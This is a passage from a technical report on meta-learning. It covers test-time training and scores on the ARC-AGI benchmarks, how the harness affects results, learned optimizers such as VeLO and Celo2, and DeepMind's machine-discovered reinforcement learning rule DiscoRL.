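The updated model solved several transformed versions of the test grid. The program then reversed each transformation and took a vote among the resulting answers, since a correct answer should recur across the versions while mistakes tend to differ. ARC allows two guesses, so the program submitted the two most common answers.

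With an 8-billion-weight model, accuracy on ARC-AGI-1's public validation puzzles rose from 18.3 to 47.1 percent. The same method reached 53.0 percent from a starting model that another group had fine-tuned, and 61.9 percent in combination with a system that writes programs to solve the puzzles. People averaged 60.2 percent. In 2024 these were striking scores, and the ablations are still useful. They used a smaller model, with 1 billion weights, on 80 puzzles:

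| Version | Puzzles solved out of 80 |
|---|---|
| No test-time training | 5 |
| Full method | 29 |
| One LoRA update shared by all puzzles | 22 |
| Training on single input–output pairs instead of leave-one-out tasks | 18 |
| No rotations or other transformations | 13 |

The transformations mattered most. The shared update trained on the demonstrations of the same 80 puzzles, so it could have learned individual rules as well as getting general practice with ARC. The seven-puzzle gap between shared and separate updates therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from each.

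Test-time training resembles MAML in that a few gradient steps adapt a starting point to one task. It differs in the outer loop: Akyürek and colleagues got their starting point from ordinary fine-tuning, without differentiating through the inner steps. This worked well enough, which agrees with what Tian and colleagues found for image classifiers.

Neither method leaves the model better off for the next puzzle. Han and colleagues put adaptation of this kind on the lowest rung of their evidence scale, L0, where the system discards its adapted state at a reset. They want any study that updates weights at test time to specify what it resets between tasks. (SEAL, a later system, learns to produce such updates for itself.)

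### ARC-AGI-2 and the competition winners

ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps the format of the original puzzles but makes the rules harder, for instance by combining several in one puzzle. The ARC Prize Foundation runs a yearly competition on it through the website Kaggle, which limits computing power and uses private test puzzles. ARC Prize reported that 1,455 teams entered in 2025 and none claimed the grand prize.

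The winning team, NVARC from NVIDIA, scored 24.03 percent at about 20 cents per puzzle. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), NVARC built on the winning entry of 2024, which had also used test-time training, and added a large amount of synthetic data (artificial puzzles to train on beforehand). The second and third place entries scored 16.53 and 12.64 percent. All three relied on test-time training and on combining the answers of several models or attempts. NVIDIA credits its win to synthetic data, test-time training and careful engineering.

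A year later, four teams passed the 2026 target of 85 percent set in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, according to OTS's *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), a press release that the winners issued in December. Yi-Chia Chen, working with the Fields Model Initiative in Vienna, came first with 91.25 percent. Her system used open-source AI and had no internet access. The press release does not describe her method, which is covered in a separate paper by Chen and Simon Frieder, so the score alone is not evidence for or against test-time training.

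Large commercial models had reached the same level earlier without Kaggle's limits. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from the summer of 2026, scored above 90 percent on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. The model scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions or demonstrations and has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting, then win. At its release, The Decoder reported in *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* that every leading model scored below 1 percent, although people had solved all 135 games.

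ARC-AGI-3 scores an AI on how many actions it needs compared with a human. The score for each level is the human's number of actions divided by the AI's, squared, up to a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 actions and an AI needs 100, the AI gets 1 percent for the level. Thinking between actions doesn't affect the score. The benchmark therefore measures fairly directly how much experience a system needs, but gives little information about how much computation the system uses on each piece of experience.

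In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new flagship model scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game.

In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model writes notes as it plays and chooses which to keep for later turns. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. These preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense the older parts of a conversation that gets too long, so the model can still use them. ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the fair comparison between companies, and the adapter score as a measure of what a model can do with its developer's tools.

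ARC Prize ran both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
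| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Reasoning effort hardly affects Astra's score in the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scores 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Longer reasoning therefore can't explain the adapter's advantage. In the Standard harness, more effort mostly helps, though for some reason the lowest setting does better than the next one up.

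RL² suggests a way to understand the gap. An agent that learns through its activations keeps what it has learned only as long as those activations last. If a programmer wiped part of an RL² agent's hidden state after every pull, the agent would have to rediscover which machine paid, however good its learning procedure was. A harness that drops a model's earlier reasoning does something similar, and the model's notes can make up for only part of the loss. The effect had already appeared with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score rose from 7.8 to 38.3 percent when OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and condensing of old context, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Chollet accepted such settings as fair if they are available to every customer and weren't developed for the benchmark.

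Astra also needed little experience. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI systems even after the systems could finish the games. In its notes, Astra invented a shorthand for the objects in a game, their positions and its planned moves.

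OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) credits it with the first score of 100 percent. The gain over September's result would be a tenth of a point if that run used the adapter, but 37 points, and much more significant, if it used the Standard harness. Chen's team came second in the competition's own ARC-AGI-3 track, which has strict limits on computation, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The team finished 1.4 points behind the winner and almost 12 ahead of NVIDIA's new entry.

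### What lies behind a higher score

A model's ARC score can rise because it learns better from a few examples, because its pretraining covered more, or because it spends more computation on each task. The headline scores do not distinguish between these causes.

Pretraining is the hardest explanation to rule out when a model does well on ARC puzzles. The designers meant the puzzles to need only basic notions such as objects, symmetry and counting, but a developer can still train a model on huge numbers of similar puzzles, as NVARC did. The model may then solve a new puzzle more by recognising it than by learning from its examples. Brown and colleagues had the same doubt about GPT-3. Public puzzles can also leak into the training data. *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, published by The Decoder, cites the company Poetiq's finding that many models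 do markedly worse on partly hidden puzzle sets than on public ones. Hiding puzzles prevents a model from remembering the answers, but the model can still benefit from having trained on similar puzzles.

Prior knowledge can also hinder adaptation. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how the model mistook one of the benchmark's games, which was about combinations of keys, for the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves acting on that mistake.

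Small systems can solve some ARC puzzles without broad pretraining. CompressARC, which trains a fresh network on each puzzle using no other data, solves 20 to 34 percent of ARC-AGI-1 and about 4 percent of ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch at test time on all the available puzzles, with the test answers hidden, and scored 44 and 7 percent on the two benchmarks. Cognizant's 75-million-weight model, which also trained only on ARC data, scored 76 and 17 percent. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, solved 13 percent of ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles without a neural network.

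These figures come from different test sets, so the comparison is rough, but all four systems score far below the 2026 winners on ARC-AGI-2. Their prior knowledge comes from their designers instead of from pretraining. The designers built in facts about grids, such as the two-dimensional layout that Cognizant's model preserves.

The rows for Astra all use the same weights, so pretraining cannot explain the differences between them. Extra reasoning and better retention both raise Astra's score. In the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 7.8 percent and Astra, the newer model, scores 62.7 percent. Since the harness is the same, something about Astra is much better, but OpenAI could have changed the training data, the training method and the amount of reasoning all at once.

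Akyürek's ablation comes closest to isolating learning from a puzzle's own examples. With the same starting model, the number of puzzles solved rose from 5 without test-time training to 29 with it. But the training takes extra computation, so we could be sure that learning made the difference only if the frozen model got the same amount, for example to make more attempts and vote over them. It would also help to hold computation fixed and vary the number of demonstrations. Performance should improve with each demonstration if the model is learning the rule from them, but should be almost as good with one as with four if it learned the rule in pretraining.

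## Learned optimizers: replacing the hand-written weight update

MAML and test-time training both change a model's weights with a hand-written optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. A learned optimizer replaces this rule with a small neural network, and an outer loop trains that network to make other networks learn faster.

Han and colleagues call for a shared starting learner, which is easier to arrange with learned optimizers than with MAML because two optimizers can train identical copies of an untrained network on the same data.

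### What an optimizer computes

In plain gradient descent, the rule is $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta g_t$, where $g_t$ is the current gradient. Most language models train with some version of Adam, which Kingma and Ba introduced in 2014. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

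$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}, \qquad \hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \quad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

Common settings are 0.9 for $\beta_1$ and 0.999 for $\beta_2$. The hats mark averages that have been corrected for starting at zero, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

Suppose one weight's gradient is always 100 and another's is always 0.01. Gradient descent moves the first weight 10,000 times as far as the second. Adam moves both by $\eta$ at each step, because it divides out the gradient's scale. If a gradient keeps flipping between 1 and −1, Adam's running average of it stays near zero, so the weight barely moves.

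AdamW, the usual version today, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. People still have to choose $\eta$, and they normally raise it over the first steps and lower it towards the end.

### A network in place of the formula

A learned optimizer replaces Adam's fraction with a network $U$, whose own weights are $\omega$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - U_\omega(g_t, m_t, v_t, \theta_t, \ldots)$$

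A learned optimizer applies the same network to each of the model's weights separately, so an optimizer trained on small models can also run on large ones. The network has to be tiny because it runs once per weight at every step. *Celo* (Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025) describes a common design in which the network outputs a direction $d$ and a magnitude $s$ for each weight, and the update is $0.001\, d\, e^{0.001 s}$.

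To train $\omega$, the outer loop picks a task, such as a small image classifier with random starting weights. The learned optimizer trains this classifier for $N$ steps, and the outer loop scores the whole run by its average loss:

$$\min_\omega \; \mathbb{E}_{T} \left[ \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} L_T\big(\theta_t(\omega)\big) \right]$$

Each data point for the outer loop is therefore a training run.

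The idea of learning the weight update has roots in the early 1990s, in Bengio's learned synaptic rule and Schmidhuber's work on a slow network that programs the weights of a fast one. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes both in its history of the field. Andrychowicz and colleagues brought the idea to deep learning in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (2016). They attached a small recurrent network to each weight and trained it by differentiating through about 20 steps of learning.

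A learned optimizer's performance depends heavily on the score it is trained to improve. *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018) compared an optimizer trained to lower the loss on training data with one trained to lower it on validation data. The first beat hand-designed optimizers on training loss but did poorly on new examples.

### Why the outer loop is hard to run

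Differentiating through a training run requires storing the intermediate results of every step, so memory use grows with the length of the run. Truncation limits memory use by scoring the update rule over only a short stretch of training, but a rule that looks best over a short stretch may be poor over a long one.

For example, take a model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, which both start at 1, and a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}(10a^2 + b^2)$. The outer loop can choose only the learning rate:

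| Learning rate | Loss at the start | After 1 step | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5.5 | 0.405 | 0.0074 |
| 0.18 | 5.5 | 3.536 | 0.0008 |

At a rate of 0.10, one step brings $a$ to zero, but $b$ then shrinks slowly. At 0.18, $a$ overshoots zero at every step, but both weights shrink steadily. An outer loop that scores only one step will show truncation bias by choosing 0.10, although 0.18 gives a loss about nine times lower after 20 steps.

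In longer runs, a slight change in the update rule can make training diverge instead of converge. At a learning rate of 0.19, each step multiplies $a$ by −0.9, and after 200 steps $a$ is close to zero. At 0.21 the factor is −1.1, and $a$ grows to about 190 million. The meta-gradient may be enormous on one side of the boundary between convergence and divergence and close to zero on the other. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020), in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, call the outer loss "extremely non-smooth".

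They used evolution strategies instead, which estimate the meta-gradient without differentiating through the run. The program shifts $\omega$ by a small random vector, runs the training, and then runs it again with the opposite shift:

$$\nabla_\omega L \approx \frac{1}{2\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon} \Big[ \big( L(\omega + \sigma\epsilon) - L(\omega - \sigma\epsilon) \big)\, \epsilon \Big]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a vector drawn from a normal distribution and $\sigma$ sets the size of the shift. The formula uses only the two scores, so the program can discard the intermediate steps. Averaging over many random shifts also smooths out cliffs like the one at a rate of 0.20.

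The drawback is noise, which takes a great many runs to average out. The 2020 work used 1,024 machines in parallel. A later variant, persistent evolution strategies, allows short stretches without truncation bias, but its estimates are even noisier. It adds up the shifts from all the earlier stretches of a run, so the score of a late stretch also counts for or against choices made near the beginning.

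### VeLO

The largest attempt so far is VeLO. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained it with about 4,000 TPU-months of computation, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's machine-learning chips for a month. The training tasks included image classifiers, language models, autoencoders and even other learned optimizers, all small enough to run quickly. Random changes to these tasks, such as rescaled weights or delayed gradients, added variety.

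For each weight matrix, VeLO runs a recurrent network that takes in summary statistics, the current loss and the fraction of the run completed. The recurrent network generates the weights of a tiny network with four units per hidden layer, which computes the update for each weight in the matrix. Because the outer loop scored complete runs by their final training loss, the loss sometimes stalls or even rises partway through a run and then drops sharply just before the end. VeLO also learned to start with small steps, enlarge them and shrink them again, a schedule that engineers usually write by hand.

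The main test used 83 tasks, each taking less than an hour on one chip. VeLO ran once per task, without tuning. It was faster than Adam with the best of many learning rates on every task, more than four times as fast on about half of them, and more than 16 times as fast on 14 percent. It also beat NAdamW, a flexible relative of Adam, with the best of 1,000 settings on over 85 percent of tasks.

These 83 tasks exclude those that use evolution strategies or train other learned optimizers. VeLO looks less dependable on a longer list of 109 tasks that includes them. Its median on the paper's scale of relative speed is 2.18, still above the tuned NAdamW's 1.75. But VeLO is close to useless in its worst cases, scoring 0.02 at the 5th percentile compared with NAdamW's 1.07.

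VeLO also does badly outside the range of its training. It was trained on runs of up to 200,000 steps, and its advantage fades as runs approach that length. On a chemistry task, it was far ahead of the tuned optimizer it was compared with for up to about 150,000 steps, but runs of 200,000 or more gave worse results than shorter ones. It also fell behind on models with more than roughly 500 million weights. With a language model of 8 billion weights, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned hand-designed optimizer that used a quarter as much data per step. VeLO also struggles to continue training a finished model, which rules out much ordinary fine-tuning.

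In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), Rezk and colleagues point out that VeLO needs the total number of training steps in advance, so it still requires a setting. In their tests on the MLCommons optimizer benchmark, VeLO was no faster than its competitors at reducing the training loss and did not reliably find better solutions. Metz and colleagues had reported that VeLO matched or beat the best of 20 Adam runs on five of six MLCommons tasks. The two groups disagree about models larger than most of those VeLO was trained on, where its developers also found weaknesses. The evidence that VeLO works well is much stronger for small models that nobody has tuned.

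A learned optimizer saves compute overall only if people use it enough to offset the compute used to train it. If VeLO halved the compute needed for every run, it would reach that point after replacing about 8,000 TPU-months of ordinary training. But the largest potential savings are in training large models, for which VeLO does not work.

### Optimizers that trained themselves

In all the systems so far, Adam or another hand-designed optimizer updated $\omega$. An optimizer that can train any network should also be able to train the network inside an optimizer, including a copy of itself. Similarly, a good enough compiler, which translates source code into machine code, can compile its own source.

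Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, removed the hand-designed optimizer completely. They started with ten learned optimizers with random weights. Each one trained ordinary models, and an optimizer picked from the same population used the results to adjust the first optimizer's weights. Learning therefore happened at three levels: the models, the optimizers that trained them, and a selection process that decided which optimizers trained the others.

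About every three hours, the program compared two random members of the population on 100 tasks. It kept the weights of the better one and the optimizer that had been training it. Half of the time, it then assigned a different optimizer, chosen at random from the population, to train those weights. One time in ten, it also drew a new length for the truncated runs, between 200 and 800 steps. This continued for ten days on a cluster with 500,000 processor cores.

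At first the optimizers learned slowly or diverged because they were random networks training one another. After several days they matched Adam when its learning rate was the same for all tasks. Their training then sped up because the optimizers doing the training had improved. By the end they outperformed Adam even when its learning rate was tuned separately for each task.

The paper shows the acceleration as learning curves but doesn't give a speedup factor. It also doesn't identify a plateau, so we can't tell from this result how far the process could have gone with more than ten days.

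This is the closest thing to recursion in the report so far, since the improved optimizers carried out the next round of improvement. It is weaker as evidence of an improver gain. To measure one, Metz and colleagues would have had to continue training one copy of a half-trained optimizer with an early member of the population and another copy with a late member, then compare the two. Without such a test, some of the acceleration could have come from the learner instead of the trainer, because a half-trained optimizer may be easier to improve than a random one. The final comparison with Adam also used the tasks from training, so it does not show how the optimizers would do on unfamiliar ones.

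People also designed the tasks, the score, the selection process and the architecture, whose inputs include running averages like Adam's. None of this could change during the ten days.

Other attempts by overlapping groups of researchers had mixed results:

| Trainer | What it trained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The finished optimizer of 2020 | New optimizers of the same design | About as good as Adam for 10,000 updates, then worse |
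| A population of ten, random at the start (2021) | One another | Ahead of Adam tuned per task, on the training tasks |
| VeLO (2022) | An optimizer of the 2020 design | Continued improvement |
| VeLO (2022) | A new copy of VeLO | Early progress, then divergence |

For the last row, Metz and colleagues used about 4,000 machines, and the loss diverged after about 500 updates. In a smaller test, averaging over four times as many tasks per update had made training more stable, so noise seems to be part of the problem. They also suspected that VeLO's architecture, in which one network generates another's weights, was too unlike the networks VeLO had learned to train. Nearly two years after the paper on the ten-day experiment, the VeLO paper concluded that self-improving optimizers were "currently out of reach".

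### Celo, AdamW and Muon

In 2022, Metz and colleagues expected learned algorithms to replace every hand-designed part of machine learning as computing power and data grew. This hasn't happened yet for optimizers. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes AdamW as the standard for language models. People designed both AdamW and its most prominent rival, Muon.

Muon updates a weight matrix as a whole, whereas AdamW updates each number in it separately. Any matrix of averaged gradients $M$ can be written as $U \Sigma V^{\top}$, where $\Sigma$ holds the strengths of its different directions. Muon replaces $M$ with approximately $UV^{\top}$, which sets all these strengths to about 1. Two directions with strengths of 10 and 0.1 then affect the update about equally. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* cites results in which training with this step, called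 orthogonalization, is roughly twice as compute-efficient as AdamW for models with billions of weights. The Kimi K2 models are pretrained with Muon.

*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) found that whether Muon or AdamW is better for fine-tuning depends on how much data the model saw in pretraining.

Training a learned optimizer now takes far less compute. Moudgil and colleagues trained Celo in 24 GPU-hours. They first trained the update rule alone, then froze it and trained a second network to set the overall step size. They report that Celo beat VeLO and 15 hand-designed optimizers on a varied set of unfamiliar tasks. Three of the four researchers, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, later presented a successor in *Celo2* (2026). They write that Celo fails on large tasks because it learns the step-size schedule as well as the update rule.

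In Celo2, the user sets the step size. The network's output is rescaled to a standard size, so the network determines only the relative sizes and directions of the weight changes. The outer loop took 4.5 GPU-hours and used only four image datasets, with the images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. The learned rule stayed stable on a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than anything in its training. On that model it did better than VeLO and a well-tuned AdamW, and in Atari games it roughly matched AdamW.

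The learned rule therefore transfers better when it controls less of the update. The one-weight example at the start of the report had a similar weakness when a learning rate tuned on one set of tasks overshot on a steeper loss. Celo2 avoids that failure by letting people set the step size, but they have to search over learning rates for each new model, which VeLO was supposed to make unnecessary.

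Celo2 also borrows Muon's orthogonalization and uses Adam for some of the weights. One variant of Celo2 differs from Muon only in that it orthogonalizes the output of the learned network instead of the averaged gradients, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the learned network. On a language model with 124 million weights, this variant finished with a loss of 3.3559 and Muon with 3.3564. The default version of Celo2, which scales its steps differently, finished at 3.3679. The gap of 0.0005 between the variant and Muon is much smaller than the gap of 0.012 between the two versions of Celo2, so the result is best read as a tie. Celo2 also needs more memory than Adam, about five numbers per weight compared with Adam's three.

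## DiscoRL: a reinforcement learning rule found by machine

Learned optimizers keep the loss fixed and change how its gradient becomes a weight update. In reinforcement learning, the loss itself is hard to choose because the environment supplies rewards but no right answers to copy. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, *Nature*, 2025) describes an outer loop that finds this part of the learning procedure. In the resulting system, DiscoRL, a second neural network produces the targets towards which the agent trains, and an ordinary optimizer updates the weights.

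People normally write such targets as formulas. In Q-learning, the agent estimates an action value $Q(s,a)$, the total discounted reward it can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step, it moves the estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the reward it just received, $s'$ is the new situation and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Part of this target is itself an estimate, a practice called bootstrapping. Suppose an agent walks down a corridor with a reward at the end. The first time it gets there, only the value of the last step rises. The next time, the step before can learn from the last step's new estimate, and so on back to the entrance. DQN combines Q-learning with a deep network. PPO, another common rule, adjusts the policy directly and limits how far it can move at once.

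### An agent with two unexplained outputs

An agent trained with DiscoRL has five outputs:

| Output | Depends on | Source of its target |
|---|---|---|
| Policy $\pi$ | observation | meta-network |
| Prediction vector $y$ | observation | meta-network |
| Prediction vector $z$ | observation and action | meta-network |
| Action value $q$ | observation and action | a standard formula based on later rewards |
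| Auxiliary policy prediction $p$ | observation and action | the agent's own policy one step later |

The vectors $y$ and $z$ have no preset meaning. The designers included both because hand-designed rules use predictions about a situation and predictions about an action in it.

The meta-network, with weights $\eta$, receives the rewards, the ends of episodes and the agent's outputs from a recording of what the agent did. It processes them from the last step to the first, since a good target for one step depends on what happened afterwards. Discounted returns are also calculated backwards. With rewards of 0, 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the returns from last step to first are 1, 0.9 and 0.81. The meta-network could learn that calculation or a very different one. It never receives the game's images, and it handles every action with the same weights, so one rule can train agents for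 games with different observations and numbers of actions. It also has a recurrent memory that lasts across updates throughout an agent's training.

The agent then trains to match the targets, which the hats mark here:

$$L(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi_\theta) + \mathrm{KL}(\hat y \,\|\, y_\theta) + \mathrm{KL}(\hat z \,\|\, z_\theta) + L_{\text{aux}}$$

The last term covers $q$ and $p$, and the program averages the whole loss over the recorded steps. If the policy gives two actions equal probability and the target probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the gradient is $0.5 - 0.8 = -0.3$ for the first action's score and $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$ for the second's. One gradient descent step of size 1 on the scores moves the policy to about 0.65 and 0.35.

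This has the form of distillation, with the meta-network as the teacher, except that this teacher can't play the game. It only turns the record of an agent's attempts into targets worth imitating.

### Why the meta-network emits targets

Some earlier methods learned a scalar loss function, which the agent minimized by gradient descent. Some update rules can be expressed with targets but not with a loss of this kind.

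Suppose A and B are successive steps in the corridor, with no discounting and no reward between them. The agent estimates a value of 0 for A and 1 for B, and its estimate for B is correct. Q-learning with a step size of 0.5 raises A's estimate to 0.5 and leaves B's at 1. Gradient descent on the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(v_A - v_B)^2$ with the same step size moves both estimates to 0.5, which makes B's estimate wrong.

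No single loss function, however well designed, can produce Q-learning's updates through its gradient. If both updates came from the gradient of one loss, $v_B$ would have to affect A's update exactly as much as $v_A$ affects B's, because mixed second derivatives are equal. In Q-learning, A's update depends on $v_B$, but B's update doesn't depend on $v_A$. A meta-network that emits targets can reproduce these updates, since the agent treats each target as a constant.

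### Discovery through twenty updates

At the start, the meta-network has random weights and its targets are useless. A large population of agents trains with it, each in its own environment, and the outer loop adjusts $\eta$ to raise the agents' rewards. Each agent trains for 20 to 200 million steps before one with random weights replaces it, which favours rules that train new agents quickly.

The meta-gradient runs through 20 of an agent's updates at a time. With plain gradient descent as the inner optimizer, each update and its dependence on $\eta$ are

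$$\theta_{i+1} = \theta_i - \alpha \nabla_\theta L(\theta_i, \eta), \qquad \frac{d\theta_{i+1}}{d\eta} = \big(I - \alpha H_i\big) \frac{d\theta_i}{d\eta} - \alpha \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \eta\, \partial \theta_i}$$

The same bracket appears in MAML, but MAML's outer loop sets only the inner loop's starting parameters. Here $\eta$ influences every update, so every update contributes a second term. After the twentieth update, the program multiplies the accumulated derivative by the gradient of the agent's expected reward, which it estimates with a conventional, hand-designed reinforcement learning method.

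A window of 20 updates is a very small part of an agent's training, so the truncation bias that affected learned optimizers could arise here too. But the agents keep their weights from one window to the next, so the outer loop at least evaluates the rule on agents both early and late in training.

Memory limits the length of the window, as it did with learned optimizers. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) describes how several members of the team reduced the memory needed. Software usually multiplies the Hessian $H_i$ by a vector by running a backward pass through another backward pass, which requires storing the results of the inner pass. Because the Hessian is symmetric, a forward pass through the backward pass gives the same product without that storage. In a representative test, this cut active memory by up to 95 percent and running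 time by 25 percent.

DiscoRL develops an idea that some of the same researchers had tried on a smaller scale. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) introduced Learned Policy Gradient, whose outer loop also discovers both what an agent should predict and how to learn from those predictions. That rule had one prediction vector, which depended on the situation but not on the action. It was learned on simple tasks such as grid-worlds and transferred to Atari games. For Learned Policy Optimisation, Lu and colleagues (2022) kept PPO and learned only the function that penalises large changes to the policy. After studying the trained network, they wrote a short formula by hand that behaves similarly. Nobody has done this for DiscoRL, whose rule is far larger.

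### Scores on Atari and on unfamiliar games

Oh and colleagues ran the discovery process on two sets of environments and named each rule after the number of environments in its set. They then froze the rules and used them to train new agents from scratch.

| Benchmark | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, 57 arcade games | used in discovery | used in discovery |
| ProcGen, 16 games with generated levels | unseen | used in discovery |
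| DMLab-30, 30 tasks in 3D worlds | unseen | used in discovery |
| Crafter, a survival game | unseen | unseen |
| NetHack, a dungeon game | unseen | unseen |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | unseen | unseen |

On Atari, Disco57 reached an interquartile mean of 13.86, ahead of every earlier rule, including MuZero, a strong DeepMind system that plans ahead. Scores are scaled so that random play is 0 and a human tester is 1, and the interquartile mean averages the middle half of them, so a few games with enormous scores can't dominate it. But the outer loop had optimised the rule on these same 57 games, so 13.86 is a training result for the rule, even though the agents were new.

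The unseen benchmarks are therefore better evidence. Disco57 beat the published methods it was compared with on ProcGen, including MuZero and PPO, and was competitive on Crafter. On NetHack, it scored well enough for third place in a 2021 competition, without the subtasks and extra rewards that the top entrants had designed from their knowledge of the game. Disco103 was about as good as Disco57 on Atari and better on the other benchmarks. It reached roughly human level on Crafter and came close to MuZero on Sokoban. Disco103's training set included ProcGen, so its improvement there is weak evidence of transfer, but neither rule was trained on Crafter or Sokoban.

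When Oh and colleagues ran the same process on 57 grid-world tasks, the resulting rule did much worse on Atari. The Atari score also fell when they removed the action values, the auxiliary policy prediction, or the predictions $y$ and $z$, and when they used smaller agents during discovery. The open-ended predictions therefore helped, but the rule also depended on the action value, a concept that people had supplied.

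Disco57 took 64 hours on 1,024 TPUv3 cores, and Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048. The larger run comes to about 170 core-months, a small fraction of VeLO's 4,000 TPU-months, though the units aren't strictly comparable. Disco57 reached its best version after about 600 million steps per game, equal to three ordinary 200-million-step Atari runs. Human researchers can easily use more than that developing a rule by hand.

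All the evaluations used few random seeds. Reinforcement learning results can vary widely from seed to seed, so small differences between DiscoRL and rival methods are less reliable than large ones.

### What the predictions encode

Because $y$ and $z$ had no predefined meaning, Oh and colleagues had to infer what they represented from how they behaved. In Ms. Pac-Man, the prediction $y$ often became sharply more confident just before a large reward. In Breakout, it tended to do so before the agent strongly preferred one action. In Beam Rider, they measured which parts of the screen most affected each output. The policy depended mostly on nearby enemies and the value mostly on the scoreboard, while the discovered predictions depended more on distant enemies.

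These examples could be cherry-picked. A more systematic test used separate networks trained to forecast future events from the agent's different outputs. The networks forecast large rewards and the future entropy of the policy (how undecided the agent would be between actions) better from the discovered predictions than from the policy or the value. So the predictions contain information about the fairly near future that the policy and the value lack.

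Two experiments indicate that the rule bootstraps. In the first, the researchers altered the agent's prediction at one step of a recording and found that the target for an earlier step changed, even when the two were several steps apart. In the second, agents learned Ms. Pac-Man less well when the rule could not use later predictions to form the targets, and worse still when it could not use the predictions at all. The first experiment alone would show only that the targets are sensitive to later predictions, which might be an accident of the network's wiring, but the loss of performance in the second shows that learning depends on this sensitivity. Nobody had programmed bootstrapping into the targets for $y$ and $z$, although the action value $q$ provided a hand-written example of it.

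### Outside tests of Disco103

Google DeepMind's code release, *DiscoRL* (2025), includes the weights of Disco103, so other researchers can train agents with the rule without repeating the discovery process. Several did so in 2026, all on a much smaller scale than the original experiments.

Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, examined the memory that the rule carries from one update to the next. In Catch, a simple game about catching a falling ball, he multiplied all rewards by a constant. Disco103 worked well with constants from 0.001 to 1,000. When he reset the memory to zero after every update, the rule worked only with constants from 1 to 1,000. The memory evidently helps the rule adjust to small rewards, which engineers often handle with a separate normalisation step.

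In another of Luo's experiments, Disco103 appeared to adapt much better than DQN, mostly because DQN was learning from outdated data. Luo reversed the effect of the agent's actions halfway through training, and Disco103 recovered much faster, with a lead of 0.516 on a normalised scale. But his DQN stored 100,000 old steps to learn from, and most of them no longer matched the game after the switch. With a store the same size as Disco103's, DQN led by 0.090, and when Luo emptied the store at the switch, DQN led by 0.315. Disco103 also failed in all 30 of Luo's runs on full Atari Pong. The first layer of the agent's network had become inactive, which suggests a faulty configuration more than a bad rule, but users of Disco103 could evidently run into the same problem.

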